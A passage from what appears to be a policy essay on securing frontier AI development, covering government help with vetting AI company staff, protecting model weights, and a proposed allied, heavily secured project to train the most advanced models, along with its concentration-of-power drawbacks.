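The government could also help with vetting without owning anything. Thiergart and colleagues suggest three routes: classified contracts, sharing information with companies, or new legal powers. The checks could stop short of a full clearance, but the government would have to guard the results well, given what happened to its own clearance files. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also favours a public-private partnership but warns that government involvement brings its own risks. Publishing a limit on what officials may do with the information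 and letting rejected staff appeal would reduce some of those risks.

Belfield goes much further, proposing a project led by the US and its allies to train the most advanced models at heavily secured sites. Allies would share control, so they would have less reason to fear suddenly losing access. Belfield thinks such a project could be more legitimate and secure than one run by a technology company or a single country, but expects it could take years or decades to build. The project would also put the strongest models under one organisation, which critics of concentrated power most want to avoid.
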